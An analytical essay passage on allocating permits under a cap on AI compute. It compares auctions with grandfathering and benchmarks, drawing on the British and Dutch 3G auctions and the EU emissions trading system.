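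They also give a short proof that an ascending auction puts licences to their best use. Suppose firm X wins licence 1 at price *p*₁ and firm Y wins licence 2 at price *p*₂. Write *X*₁ for what licence 1 is worth to firm X, and so on. The bidding has stopped, so neither firm would rather have the other's licence at the other's price:

*X*₁ − *p*₁ ≥ *X*₂ − *p*₂ and *Y*₂ − *p*₂ ≥ *Y*₁ − *p*₁.

Adding the two inequalities makes the prices cancel, leaving *X*₁ + *Y*₂ ≥ *X*₂ + *Y*₁. Swapping the licences therefore can't increase the total value. Giving one to a losing bidder can't either, because the losers dropped out when the price passed what a licence was worth to them. The proof assumes that each firm knows what a licence is worth to it, that it can pay that much, and that this value doesn't depend on who wins the other licences. The last two assumptions are doubtful for AI laboratories.

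Auctions also give the scarcity rent to the public. Officials judged the contest for Britain's previous mobile licences, and the winning firms originally paid about £40,000 for them. The 3G auction raised £22.5 billion. If such money replaces taxes, the economy gains again, because taxes discourage work and investment. Klemperer (2002), in *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, puts the usual estimates of this damage at 17 to 56 cents for every extra dollar of tax. On those figures, the 60 that an auction raises in the example would save the economy about 10 to 34, more than the 3 lost when C runs out of cash.

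That saving depends on what the government does with the money. *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B to pay for ripping out Huawei* (Stan, 2026) reports that the FCC raised about $3.5 billion from a spectrum auction in June 2026, and that up to $3.3 billion of it will repay a Treasury loan for removing Huawei equipment from American networks. Using auction revenue this way saves taxes only if the government would have paid for the removal anyway.

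Peter Cramton and Suzi Kerr applied the same reasoning to carbon in *Tradeable Carbon Permit Auctions* (2002). They recommended quarterly clock auctions, partly because the revenue could replace damaging taxes and partly because selling permits gives governments and firms less to argue about. An auction also treats old and new firms alike in one respect, since A and C would each pay 6 for a permit.

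Firms often object that high licence fees will raise prices for customers. Binmore and Klemperer reply that a company charges whatever price earns it the most, regardless of what it has already paid for its licence, just as a developer who inherited land sells houses for as much as one who bought the land at full price. The comparison is less exact for compute permits that last only a year, because they would be a running cost. But the cap would already have fixed the amount of compute, and therefore the quantity of AI services that firms could sell, so giving the permits away would mostly make the firms richer.

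### Bidders short of cash

C's lack of cash reduces the total value from 88 to 85, as it did when C had to buy its permits from other firms. A sealed-bid auction could be even worse for C than a clock auction, where it can see the price and adjust. C would have to choose its sealed bids in advance, and if it bid its full value for two blocks, it could end up owing more than 12. To be safe, it would have to bid no more than 6 each for two blocks, or no more than 12 for one.

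Che, Gale and Kim (2013) study this problem in general in *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents*. In their model, many applicants each want one permit. They differ in how much they value it and, independently, in how much money they have. When the permits are sold, they go to everyone whose value and wealth are both above the price. Some applicants who value a permit highly but have little money go without, while richer applicants who value it less get one.

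Suppose there are permits for a quarter of the applicants, and that applicants' wealth and the value they place on a permit are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ideally, the permits would go to the applicants with values above 0.75, whose average value is 0.875. In an auction, the price settles at 0.5, because half of the applicants value a permit above that and half of those can pay. The winners' average value is then only 0.75. If officials gave the permits out at random and banned resale, the average would be 0.5. If they allowed resale, it would be about 0.78, which is better than the auction.

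Random distribution does well here because some applicants who value a permit highly but have little money get one free and keep it, while recipients who value theirs less sell. Che and colleagues prove that random distribution generally beats a market in their model. Allowing resale after an auction doesn't have the same effect, because the applicants who missed out still can't pay and nobody who bought a permit wants to sell it for less than the auction price.

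The result undermines the claim that auctions always allocate permits to the best users, though in this illustration random distribution closes only about a quarter of the gap. The model also fits AI only loosely. It has many applicants, who each want one permit and don't care who gets the rest. And a laboratory's wealth is probably related to how much it can do with compute, because investors give more money to laboratories they expect to do well. Che and colleagues say their result can still hold with such a link, as long as enough applicants with high values can't quite afford the price. Many start-ups and university groups may be in that position, but probably few of the largest laboratories are.

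Defenders of auctions reply that investors will fund a good plan, such as C's plan for a third permit. According to Che and colleagues, a lender might refuse because it cannot judge the plan, because it cannot check afterwards how much the permit earned, or because the plan depends on effort that no contract can enforce.

The lender's risk would depend partly on how long permits last. If a permit to own chips lasted for ten years and C could sell it, the lender could take the permit if C failed to repay the loan. A one-year permit to use compute would be poor collateral, because C would probably have used it up by the time it defaulted.

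The evidence from the British sale is hard to interpret. Binmore and Klemperer doubt that firms miss many very profitable investments because they can't raise the money. They point out that by summer 2001 at least four of the five winners, including the newcomer, had arranged the funding for their new networks. But a shortage of cash would show up among the losers. The first bidder withdrew when the cheapest licence passed £2 billion, and four more followed almost immediately. It later emerged that several of them had secured funding only up to £2 billion. Binmore and Klemperer take this as a sign that the bidders agreed about what a licence was worth. That may be right, since a backer who thinks a licence is worth £2 billion won't lend more. But the same facts would also fit firms that believed in their plans and couldn't convince their banks.

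### Paying to keep a rival out

Suppose an incumbent earns 20 a year as the only firm in its market, and one more permit comes up for sale. If a newcomer wins it, the newcomer will earn 5 and the incumbent's profit will fall to 12. The newcomer will bid up to 5, and the incumbent will bid up to 8 to avoid losing that much profit, so the incumbent wins the permit for about 5.

The incumbent may have very little use for the permit. If it would earn 18 with nobody holding the permit, using the permit adds only 2 to its profit. The other 6 it would pay is foreclosure value, the amount a firm will pay to keep a permit from a rival, beyond what it would earn by using the permit.

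The incumbent can outbid the newcomer here because competition would reduce the two firms' combined profit from 20 to 17. Competition usually does reduce profits, since firms undercut each other and customers pay less. This has a perverse effect, which van Damme (2002), in *The Dutch UMTS-Auction*, points out. The more customers would gain from competition, the less the newcomer expects to earn and the less it can bid. (UMTS is the technical name for 3G.)

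Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made the argument about patents in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). They concluded that a monopolist would outspend a potential rival to patent a competing technology first, even if the rival was better at research. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) note in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that most earlier models predicted vigorous competition for patents because no firm in them could pull ahead. Gilbert and Newbery's model leaves out chance, which is a strong assumption about research but a reasonable one about auctions, where the highest bidder is certain to win.

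Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that Gilbert and Newbery had assumed a patent could never be sold. If its owner can sell it, the better researcher always wins the patent race, but a single firm still ends up with all the production. In the example above, the two firms would earn 3 more as one business than as two, so one has a reason to buy the other. Tradable permits would therefore help customers only if competition authorities blocked such deals, which they don't always do. The FCC once sold two satellite radio licences on condition that nobody could win both, and later allowed the two winners to merge.

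Cramton and colleagues show that the incentive grows with the size of the incumbent. Suppose each licence earns 7 if no newcomer enters and 6 if one does. The newcomer will bid up to 6. An incumbent that already has *M* licences will bid up to

6 + (*M* + 1) × (7 − 6),

because winning protects the profit on every licence it owns as well as on the new one. With two licences it will bid up to 9. With nine, the number of blocks that A uses now, it will bid up to 16. A large firm can therefore outbid a small one for reasons that have nothing to do with how well it would use the licence. Cramton and colleagues also warn against assuming that this is always what happens, because a firm with a network already in place may really be able to use extra spectrum more cheaply. In the same way, a laboratory with a large data centre may get more out of an extra block than a newcomer would.

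Keeping a rival out is much harder when the permits come in many identical blocks. To prevent C from getting any, A and B would have to bid more than 11 for all ten. They would pay about 110 for blocks worth 75 to them and lose 35, when they could have bought their usual seven blocks and come out 16 ahead. If permits lasted only a year, they would have to do this every year, and each would prefer the other to pay for it.

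Limiting C to one block would cost A far less, because C can afford two blocks at a price of 6 but only one at 6.1. If A asks for six blocks and holds out until the price reaches 6.1, C has to give up its second block, which was worth 10 to it. A pays 36.6 for blocks worth 45 and keeps 8.4 instead of 10. A therefore gives up 1.6 to halve C's compute, and the total value falls from 85 to 80. This is worth doing if C's second block would have taken more than 1.6 from A's business. A rich incumbent can thus exploit a rival's cash limit at little cost, and officials who looked only at the price would hardly notice, because it rises by just 0.1.

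### What bids leave out

Even if every firm had enough cash and no interest in hurting its rivals, a bid would measure only what the permit is worth to the bidder. Van Damme distinguishes "value efficiency", where licences go to the firms that value them most, from "market efficiency", where they go to the firms that contribute most to public welfare. He complains that Dutch officials treated the two as the same.

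For compute, the gap between what a firm will bid and what its use is worth to the public could be wide. Suppose A would use its fourth block, worth 7 to A, for a project with an expected cost of 3 to everyone else, while B would use the same block safely for something worth 6. The public would be better off by 2 if B had the block, but A outbids B. A careless firm might even be able to bid more because it saves money on testing. Researchers who give their results away have the opposite problem. A university group working on AI safety might produce something very useful to every laboratory, but it can't charge for it, so it can't bid much.

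Governments that auction spectrum often deal with public aims by attaching conditions. Britain required each 3G winner to build a network covering 80 per cent of the population by 2007. The FCC set a minimum price of $4.64 billion for one block of frequencies that came with open-access rules, and planned to sell it again without the rules if nobody bid that much. A compute permit could likewise require safety testing or outside audits. Firms that found the conditions expensive would then bid less. (They might also lobby against them.)

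Officials can enforce a firm's promise if they can define it in advance and check it later. Binmore and Klemperer discuss contests in which firms promise low prices or creativity. They argue that nobody can sensibly fix the price of a product that doesn't exist yet, and that it is unclear how a regulator would punish a firm for being insufficiently creative. A promise to develop AI responsibly would be just as hard to enforce.

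### The British and Dutch sales of 2000

Britain and the Netherlands sold 3G licences within a few months of each other, under very similar rules. Both used ascending auctions with many rounds and let each bidder win only one licence. To stay in the auction, a bidder had to hold the highest bid on a licence or raise the bid on one each round, though it could pass a few times.

| | Britain, March–April 2000 | Netherlands, July 2000 |
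|---|---|---|
| Licences for sale | 5 | 5 |
| Existing mobile operators | 4 | 5 |
| Bidders | 13 | 6 |
| Newcomers among the bidders | 9 | 1 |
| Newcomers that won | 1 | 0 |
| Revenue | about €39 billion | less than €3 billion |
| Revenue per head | €650 | €170 |

Britain offered one more licence than there were incumbents, and it reserved one for a newcomer. Each of the nine newcomers therefore had some chance of winning, and they kept bidding. After 150 rounds, Vodafone paid about £6 billion for a large licence, the other three incumbents paid about £4 billion each for smaller ones, and the newcomer TIW paid £4.4 billion for the licence that the incumbents couldn't bid for. The media had expected all five licences together to raise between £2 billion and £5 billion.

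The Dutch government had forecast almost €10 billion from its auction, in which there was an incumbent for every licence. Several strong foreign firms that might have bid on their own joined incumbents instead. Deutsche Telekom's mobile arm teamed up with Ben, the smallest operator, and Hutchison, a Hong Kong conglomerate, teamed up with KPN, the largest. Another company withdrew 20 minutes before the start. The only bidder left besides the incumbents and their partners was Versatel, a small data-network firm that had openly said it wanted the incumbents to offer it access to their networks. One incumbent, Telfort, threatened in a letter to hold Versatel liable for damages if it kept bidding. Versatel complained to the government without success and dropped out.

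Klemperer blames the ascending format for strong bidders' advantage. An incumbent in such an auction can always top a weaker firm's bid, so the weaker firm has no reason to spend money on taking part. If each firm instead makes one secret bid and the winner pays its own bid, the strong firm will try not to overpay and may bid too low, which gives the weaker firm a chance. When Britain expected to have only four licences to sell, it planned to include a round of secret bids among the last five firms, although all four winners would have paid the lowest winning bid. It dropped the idea when a fifth licence became available.

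Klemperer had a stake in the comparison because he had advised the British government, but he also predicted the Dutch result before the auction. Timing also explains some of the difference, since Britain sold first, when enthusiasm for 3G was at its height and nobody yet knew which firms were strongest. Even so, Klemperer estimates that the licences should have brought in more than €300 per head in every country that sold them in 2000.

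The EU's sealed-bid format, like the British plan, charges every winner the same price. This would probably help weak bidders less than charging each winner its own bid. When all winners pay the same price, a strong firm can bid close to its full value and usually pay less, so it has less reason to bid low and risk losing.

It is also unclear how much foreclosure affected the Dutch result. By van Damme's rough calculation, a licence was worth about €5 billion to an incumbent and only €0.5 billion to a newcomer, because the incumbent had a larger share of customers, an earlier start and a cheaper network. The calculation leaves out any profit that an incumbent would lose to a new competitor, so on these figures the incumbents would have won even without a foreclosure motive. Dutch customers were also not obviously worse off than British ones, since both countries ended up with five licence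 holders, and three of the Dutch firms had entered the market only about two years earlier.

Those three together had just 20 per cent of Dutch subscribers, so their local market share doesn't explain how they kept up with KPN. Their owners included British Telecom, France Telecom and Deutsche Telekom. TIW, the newcomer that won in Britain, belonged largely to Hutchison. Every winner in the two auctions was a very large company or had one behind it. This fits the suspicion that auctions favour wealth better than it fits the suspicion that they favour incumbents, although rich parent companies can bring experience and customers as well as cash.

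### Who could bid for compute

The size of each lot also affects which firms can take part. The FCC's auction of June 2026 offered 200 licences, as Telecompaper reported in *FCC starts auction of 200 5G-grade spectrum licences*. Seventeen companies qualified to bid, and the sale raised $3.5 billion, according to Telecompaper's *US raises USD 3.5 billion in auction of 5G spectrum*. That is an average of about $17.5 million for each licence on offer, against £4 billion or more for one of Britain's nationwide licences. A regional company could afford the first sum but not the second. Cramton and colleagues warn that licences can also be too small, because a firm with bigger plans may not be able to win all the licences it needs.

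Compute permits could be even smaller. If a permit to run one H100-equivalent for a year cost a hypothetical $1,000, a newcomer could buy permits for 10,000 of them for $10 million. OpenAI would have to pay $1.7 billion a year to keep using the compute it had at the end of 2025. Small permits would let smaller firms bid, but the price would still depend on what the richest firms were willing to pay.

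Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to companies that could pay for permits out of their large advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have depended heavily on outside investors. In September 2025 Salmon described AI companies as losing billions of dollars a month, but losses had not deterred investors. CoreWeave, which rents out chips, was then worth more than $50 billion, even though analysts expected its losses to grow tenfold that year to $650 million.

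The claim that investors will fund a good plan, then, looks fairly strong for the best-known firms. But investors change their minds. Analysts' forecasts for the Swiss 3G auction were as high as €1,000 per head after the British sale, but had fallen to between €400 and €600 by the week before the auction was due to begin. In a yearly auction of compute permits, a similar slump would limit OpenAI's or Anthropic's bids much more than Google's. Google might then win more permits even if no firm's ability to use them had changed.

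Some of the possible bidders also own stakes in others. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Britain had a similar problem while preparing its 3G auction. Two companies jointly owned one of the mobile operators, and until one bought the other out in 1999, the government could have let only one of the three win a licence. If only one of a group of linked firms could win a compute auction, Anthropic might have to stay out whenever Google took part. If linked firms could bid separately, Google could help pay for Anthropic's bids, which an independent start-up in C's position would have to match alone.

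## Grandfathering and the advantage of existing labs

A government that expects start-ups to lose auctions could give the permits away instead. Under grandfathering, each firm gets permits for the same fraction of its past compute use, set so that the total fits the cap.

In the example, the firms together used 15 blocks before the cap and may use 10 after it, so each receives two thirds of what it used. A gets 6 blocks and B gets 4. At a price of 6 per block, this is a yearly gift of 36 to A and 24 to B. C and D used no blocks before the cap, so they receive none.

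The table shows what each party has left after paying for any permits it buys, if C has only its 12 in cash.

| | Before the cap | Auction | Grandfathering, no trade | Grandfathering with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 10 | 45 | 46 |
| B | 39 | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treasury | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 93 | 85 | 75 | 85 |

With trade, C spends its 12 on two permits and ends up with the same 9 as in the auction. Those two columns differ only in that A and B keep the 60 that the treasury would have collected.

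C's position is still weaker than the table suggests. It has to buy from A and B, which may refuse to sell to a rival. A's gift is also worth three times C's cash, and A receives it every year. A can spend the money on researchers, chips or a long price war.

### Compensation, consent and continuity

One argument for free permits is that they compensate firms for investments made before anyone expected a cap. Firm A built data centres for nine blocks, and an auction would cut its yearly profit from 54 to 10.

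In carbon markets, giving away a small share of the allowances may be enough to protect firms' profits. Hafstead, Goulder and Dworsky (2010), in *Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods Under a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program*, modelled a greenhouse gas cap for the whole US economy and found that giving away fewer than 15 per cent of the allowances would generally prevent profit losses.

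In the example, by contrast, even all ten permits wouldn't fully compensate A and B, because the permits are worth 60 and an auction costs the two 77. But the example holds the value of each block fixed, so customers pay none of the cost. If the shortage of AI services made every block worth 4 more to its user, and C had enough cash to bid for all it wanted, the price of a permit would rise from 6 to 10. A and B would still lose 77 in an auction, because the higher permit price would cancel their extra revenue, but 7.7 free permits would now cover the loss. If each block became worth 14 more, fewer than four would be enough. The case for compensation therefore depends on how much laboratories could charge their customers.

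The case for compensating existing labs also weakens with time. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a free share meant to pay for them should shrink to zero over about the same period. If A still received six free blocks in year fifteen, the government would be compensating it for machines it had scrapped long before.

Another argument for grandfathering is that a cap needs the consent of those who could block it. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector*, describe winning the support of large emitters as a main purpose of free allocation, both in the EU and in earlier American programmes. Large laboratories, or the governments of the countries where they are based, might accept a cap only if it cost them little. Grandfathering with trade costs A 8 a year and B 9, instead of 44 and 33 under an auction. Someone who thinks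 the cap prevents a disaster might consider the combined difference of 60 a year a reasonable price for it.

Free permits can give incumbents a reason to want a tight cap, since scarcity makes their permits more valuable. André and de Castro treat this as a danger. They find that when one firm leads the market and another follows, the incentive to collude on the permit price grows with the leader's free allocation and doesn't depend on the follower's. Grandfathering gives the most permits to the largest user, which will often be the leader. A safety regulator might mind a high permit price less than a competition authority would, but customers would still pay for it.

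The objection to winning firms' consent with free allowances is that the government may have to keep giving them out. Firms that receive something valuable every year will campaign to keep it, and the extra money helps them do so. A government could limit this by writing an end date into the original law, though the EU's experience suggests that firms will later ask for an extension.

Finally, free permits avoid disruption. A laboratory in the middle of a long training run, or with millions of customers, would not have to stop because it had misjudged an auction. This is a good reason to give free permits in the first year or two, but a weaker reason to keep them, because firms can learn to buy what they need. Zaklan found that when most European power producers lost their free allowances in 2013, the larger ones replaced them mainly by buying more. That market had thousands of participants,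 however, and a laboratory that had to buy from four rivals might have more trouble.

### Free allowances and electricity prices

The EU gave away nearly all the allowances when it started its carbon market. Each government wrote a plan that set a national cap and divided it among plants (Melnick, 2024, *Domestic Politics in the European Union's Emissions Trading System*). EU law required governments to give away at least 95 per cent of allowances from 2005 to 2007 and at least 90 per cent from 2008 to 2012. Melnick calls this rule a political subsidy that ensured the member states would take part. In the first period, governments issued more than two billion allowances a year, and power stations received about 60 per cent of them.

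Many of the first national plans were too generous. Large plants in particular often received far more allowances than they needed, and by the end of 2007 an allowance was worth almost nothing. The European Commission could reject a national plan and often did, especially before the second period. A compute treaty that let each country set the cap for its own laboratories would give governments the same reason to be generous, so it would need a central body willing to reject caps that were too high.

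While allowances still had a price, electricity companies charged customers for allowances they had received free. A generator that burns coal uses up allowances it could have sold, so it will run only if the price of electricity covers their market value. Sijm and colleagues calculate that at €20 a tonne, carbon adds €17 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from a typical coal plant and €9.60 to one from an efficient gas plant. The most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the price that all plants receive. If that plant burns coal, the price rises by €17 and profits change as follows.

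| Plant | Carbon cost (€ per MWh) | Change in profit if it buys its allowances | Change in profit if they are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 17.00 | 0 | +17.00 |
| Gas | 9.60 | +7.40 | +17.00 |
| Nuclear | 0 | +17.00 | +17.00 |

The nuclear plant needs no allowances but still gains from the higher electricity price. When a gas plant sets the price, electricity goes up by only €9.60, and a coal plant that has to buy its allowances loses €7.40. So the firms that needed compensation were those that emitted more carbon per unit of electricity than the plant setting the price.

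To see whether companies behaved this way, Sijm and colleagues compared German and Dutch electricity prices with the costs of fuel and carbon in 2005. They estimated that companies passed on 78 to 80 per cent of the carbon cost in Dutch contracts for delivery the following year. For the equivalent German contracts, the estimates were 60 per cent at off-peak times and 117 per cent at peak times. The 117 per cent figure is probably too high, because rising gas prices also pushed up peak electricity prices that year. In September 2005 the German public began to argue about whether companies should charge for allowances they had received free, and the companies became more cautious about doing so. After their managers defended the practice in public, traders went back to it.

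Sijm and colleagues modelled the power markets in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands and estimated the gain from free allowances at €5.3 billion to €7.7 billion, with carbon at €20 a tonne. Their model doesn't allow for new power stations, and they offer the figures only as a rough guide to size. Keppler and Cruciani (2010), in *Rents in the European power sector due to carbon trading*, valued the free allowances for the whole European power sector at roughly €13 billion a year from 2005 to 2007. Adding low-carbon producers' gains from higher electricity prices brought the total to more than €19 billion a year. They also concluded that the sector would remain better off than before the carbon market even if it had to buy every allowance.

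The market analysis firm Point Carbon (2008) attributed these windfalls to a political decision and not to improper conduct by the generators, which seems right. Higher prices are also part of how a carbon market works, because they encourage customers to use less. The objection is that the generators kept the money. Point Carbon also noted that free allowances for a high-carbon plant weaken the incentive to build a cleaner one.

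A laboratory with free compute permits would probably charge customers for them too. Laboratories that are losing money to attract users might hold their prices down for a while, but with the cap limiting supply, some laboratories would have to raise prices or turn customers away. The European evidence suggests that customers might well pay most of the cost. If they did, the laboratories would need much less compensation than the fixed values in the example imply.

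### Choosing the base years

Grandfathering rewards past use, so someone has to decide which years count. Britain's first national plan, published in January 2004, divided the cap among sectors by their projected emissions, then divided each sector's allowances among its plants by their average emissions, generally from 1998 to 2003.

Both steps can be manipulated. A sector can exaggerate its forecast. A plant can't change its past emissions, but it can raise current ones if it expects them to count towards its allocation. Companies had warning during about half of the base period, because the Commission published its first outline of the market in 2000. Averaging over six years weakened the incentive to inflate emissions, because an extra tonne in one year added only a sixth of a tonne to the average.

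Suppose the government announces that next year will be the base year for compute. If A raises its use from 9 blocks to 12 and B stays at 6, A's allocation rises from 6 permits to 6.67. The extra two thirds of a permit is worth 4 a year. Even if A loses 2 on each of the three extra blocks, it recovers that one-time loss of 6 by the end of the second year of permits. But if B also raises its use, to 8 blocks, the total is 20, and A gets 6 permits again and B gets 4. Neither firm has gained a permit, and together they have added five blocks of computing just before a cap that was supposed to reduce it.

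The reward for each additional block in the base year is approximately

(cap ÷ total past use) × (1 − the firm's share of past use).

The last term appears because a firm's extra use also reduces what its existing blocks earn. A's next block would earn it about 0.27 of a permit, B's 0.4 and C's 0.67. Newcomers therefore gain the most from each extra block, although they have the least money to buy it.

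Firms would rush to buy chips between the announcement of a cap and the end of the base period. Factories can't expand quickly, so the rush would mostly raise chip prices, and the chips would go to the firms with the most money or the earliest orders. Grandfathering with a late base year would then favour wealthy firms much as an auction would, except that the money would go to chip makers instead of the treasury. If the formula counted use instead of ownership, firms could also run pointless jobs on machines they already had, and an auditor might struggle to tell a pointless training run from an unsuccessful one.

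The rush could also undermine the cap's purpose, as early overproduction does in Costello and Grainger's model. The extra chips would still exist after the cap began, and their owners would press for a looser cap. If the cap collapsed, they could switch the chips on at once.

Announcing the cap only after the base period has ended could keep laboratories from raising their compute use to gain a larger allocation, but governments can rarely keep such plans secret, and proposals for compute caps have already been published. An old base period also suits a fast-growing industry poorly. Suppose two laboratories each use 1 unit of compute in the first year, and one then quadruples its use every year while the other doubles it. A first-year base would give them equal allocations, even though the first would be using four times as much compute as the second by the third year.

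| Base period | Fast laboratory's use | Slow laboratory's use | Fast laboratory's share of permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Average of years 1 to 3 | 7 | 2.3 | 75% |
| Year 3 | 16 | 4 | 80% |

If year 1 is the base year, the slow laboratory gets half of the permits although it now does only a fifth of the computing. Averaging across years doesn't help much, because year 3 accounts for 16 of the fast laboratory's 21 units. A firm that inflated its use in the final year would still get most of the benefit.

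Old records may also be poor. Melnick notes that researchers have no plant-level emissions data from before the EU system began, so outsiders can't easily check the figures in the first plans. For compute, outsiders are unsure even how much Google DeepMind uses compared with the rest of Google. A regulator would have to choose between older baseline years, which firms could no longer manipulate, and more recent ones, which it could audit.

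The regulator would face pressure to update the baseline years, whichever ones it chose. With updating, a lab's compute use in one period would count towards its allocation in the next. Böhringer and Lange's *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances* analyses this problem in a two-period model, where firms foresee that their current actions will affect their later allowances.

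This does not always send permits to the wrong firms. Suppose every block a firm uses this year earns it future permits worth 3, and newcomers earn them on the same terms. Each block is then worth 3 more to every firm, so the order of the bids doesn't change. If C had enough cash, the ten best uses would still get the permits, but at a price of 9 instead of 6. With only 12 in cash, C can now afford one block instead of two, and the total falls from 85 to 81. So even an apparently neutral updating rule hurts firms that are short of money.

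Firms may also buy permits to convince the regulator that they need them. In *Trading for the Future*, Harstad and Eskeland (2006) consider a government that wants to give more permits to the firms that most need them but can't observe need directly. Firms buy extra permits to appear needier, which pushes the price above what the permits are worth in use. Harstad and Eskeland find that this effect is strong enough to make a ban on trading better when the firms are similar, permits are very scarce and the government redistributes them often.

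A tight compute cap with yearly updates would meet the last two conditions but might not meet the first, because laboratories differ a lot in what they can do with a block. In the example, banning trade reduces the total from 85 to 75, so a ban would make sense only if the wasteful buying reduced the total by more than 10. A fixed base period would remove the incentive altogether if the laboratories believed the government would keep it fixed.

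### New plants and closed plants

Pure grandfathering gives newcomers nothing, so European governments modified it. In the first two trading periods, they commonly reserved free emissions allowances for new plants and often gave them out first come, first served. In 2013 a single EU reserve replaced the national ones, holding 5 per cent of all allowances for the years to 2020.

A reserve of that size may suit cement, where a new plant is a small addition to an old industry. A new AI laboratory can gain a large share of its industry in a few years. xAI began in 2023, and by the end of 2025 its successor, SpaceXAI, accounted for about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to the five leading laboratories. If 2022 had been the base year, xAI would have started with no permits, and a 5 per cent reserve would have covered only about half of that share even if no other newcomer had applied.

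In the example, 5 per cent is half a block. A reserve of one block would make up for C's shortage of cash. But if officials served applicants in order of arrival, D might apply first and sell the permit for 6. Officials could require recipients to build a data centre first, which would keep out pure speculators. But a newcomer might then build a data centre that was worth having only for the permits that came with it.

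Governments also have to decide what happens when a recipient closes. Britain started its own emissions trading scheme in 2021, after leaving the EU's. The National Audit Office's *UK Emissions Trading Scheme* (2025) reported that under the original rules, companies could make windfall profits by shutting a plant part-way through a year, worth up to £49 million in 2022. Some airlines also received more free allowances than they needed. The scheme's authority has since closed both loopholes.

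If firms lose their permits when they close, some may keep unprofitable operations going just to hold on to them. A failing laboratory might run its chips on work that nobody wanted. If it could close and keep its permits, it would sell them to someone with a better use for the compute, but the public would be subsidizing a company that no longer did AI work. Free permits that expire after a fixed period would reduce both problems.

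### Benchmarks in place of past emissions

When the EU moved to auctions in 2013, it also replaced the national caps with a single EU-wide cap. Manufacturers kept their free allocation, while most power producers lost theirs.

Drew (2010), in *New rules, new politics, same actors*, explains why the two groups fared differently. The generators had done well under the first rules because they could charge customers for their allowances. Energy-intensive manufacturers said they could not, and they were also paying the resulting higher electricity prices. These manufacturers lobbied mostly separately over the first rules but formed an alliance before the next. Businesses that depend on AI services might become a similar counterweight to the labs if permits made those services much more expensive.

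For manufacturers, the EU replaced past emissions with a benchmark. Melnick gives the formula for a plant's yearly allocation:

free allowances = benchmark × past output × leakage factor × correction factor.

The benchmark is a number of allowances per tonne of product, based on the most efficient tenth of producers. The leakage factor depends on the risk that carbon costs would drive production abroad, and it falls over time for industries where that risk is low. The correction factor reduces all allocations by the same proportion if their total would otherwise be too high.

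Suppose two plants each make 100,000 tonnes a year of a product with a benchmark of 0.7, and the other factors are 1. Each plant receives 70,000 allowances. If one emits 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product, it needs 80,000 allowances and has to buy 10,000. If the other emits 0.6 tonnes, it needs 60,000 and can sell 10,000. Grandfathering would have given the dirtier plant more allowances than the cleaner one.

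The same method would change the division between A and B. Suppose each produced 90 units of AI services before the cap, A with nine blocks and B with six. B is more efficient, so its rate of 15 units per block becomes the benchmark. The formula gives each firm six blocks, or 12 in total, so a correction factor of five sixths reduces each allocation to five. Compared with grandfathering, B gains one block and A loses one. C still gets nothing because it has no past output.

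The leakage factor has been hard to limit to special cases. CE Delft's *Does the energy intensive industry obtain windfall profits through the EU ETS?* (2010) reports that rough calculations in 2009 showed virtually all of Europe's energy-intensive industry qualifying for free allocation. Laboratories under a national compute cap would surely argue that they too might move abroad, and some might be right. This argument would be weak under a treaty that covered every country with large data centres.

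### Free allocation in 2026

Melnick calculates that free allowances fell from well over 90 per cent of the EU cap in the first years to 35 per cent by 2022. The EU then adopted a border levy to replace much of what remained. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, describes the levy as a tax on certain imports based on the emissions from making them. If foreign producers pay for carbon too, European ones have less need of free allowances. According to the law firm Chatham Partners, current law phases out free allocation between 2026 and 2034 for the industries that the levy covers.

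That timetable is now in doubt. In June 2026, member states approved updated benchmarks only after the European Commission promised to review its method and give industry more free allowances, as Makuch (2026) reported in *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions*. The Commission's proposed benchmarks would let companies cover about 75 per cent of their emissions with free allowances, according to EcoPolitic's *The European Commission has presented new benchmarks for CO₂ emissions*.

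In July the Commission proposed a wider reform. It would continue free allocation beyond 2030 and end it for the border-levy industries in 2038 instead of 2034, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). The cap would also fall more slowly, by 3.7 per cent a year from 2031 and 1.7 per cent from 2036, compared with 4.4 per cent from 2028 under current law. ICAP, an international forum on carbon markets, reports that the border-levy industries would get back 15 per cent of the allocation they had been due to lose, starting in 2028. The law firm Linklaters estimates that a separate proposal would give industry another €6 billion of free allowances for 2026 to 2030. Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the main reform before it can become law.

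*EU Emissions Trading System* (2026), a fact sheet from the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, describes what companies would have to do in return. From 2031, a company would have to invest at least the full value of its free allowances within the EU over each five-year period. It would receive 80 per cent of the allowances in yearly instalments once officials had approved its plan, and the rest only after they had verified the investment and a significant cut in emissions. For the first period, it might not receive the rest until 2037. A company that never invested would lose the last 20 per cent but keep the other 80, unless it had moved production out of the EU. Clean Air Task Force doubts that withholding 20 per cent is a strong enough incentive.

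A government could attach similar conditions to free compute permits and require laboratories to spend their value on safety research. The European design suggests holding back more than a fifth of the permits until an auditor has checked the work.

More than twenty years after the market opened, governments are still negotiating over free allowances they had planned to withdraw. This supports the worry that recipients will defend what they have. However, most power companies lost their free allocation once their windfalls became well known, and the overall free share fell by more than half.

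### What a laboratory produces

To apply a benchmark to AI, a regulator would have to define a unit of output. A tonne of cement is much the same whoever makes it, but an answer from an AI model can range from a one-line translation to a week of programming.

Suppose the regulator counted answers and based the benchmark on a large model. A model a tenth of that size needs roughly a tenth of the computing for an answer of the same length, so its owner would receive about ten times the permits it needed. Firms would have a reason to serve many short answers that need little computing. Counting tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, would account for length but not model size, and would encourage firms to make their models produce longer answers. The regulator could write separate benchmarks for different kinds of model, as Bornstein and Bedi's proposal for AI would require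 in some form, but firms would then argue over which category each new model belonged in.

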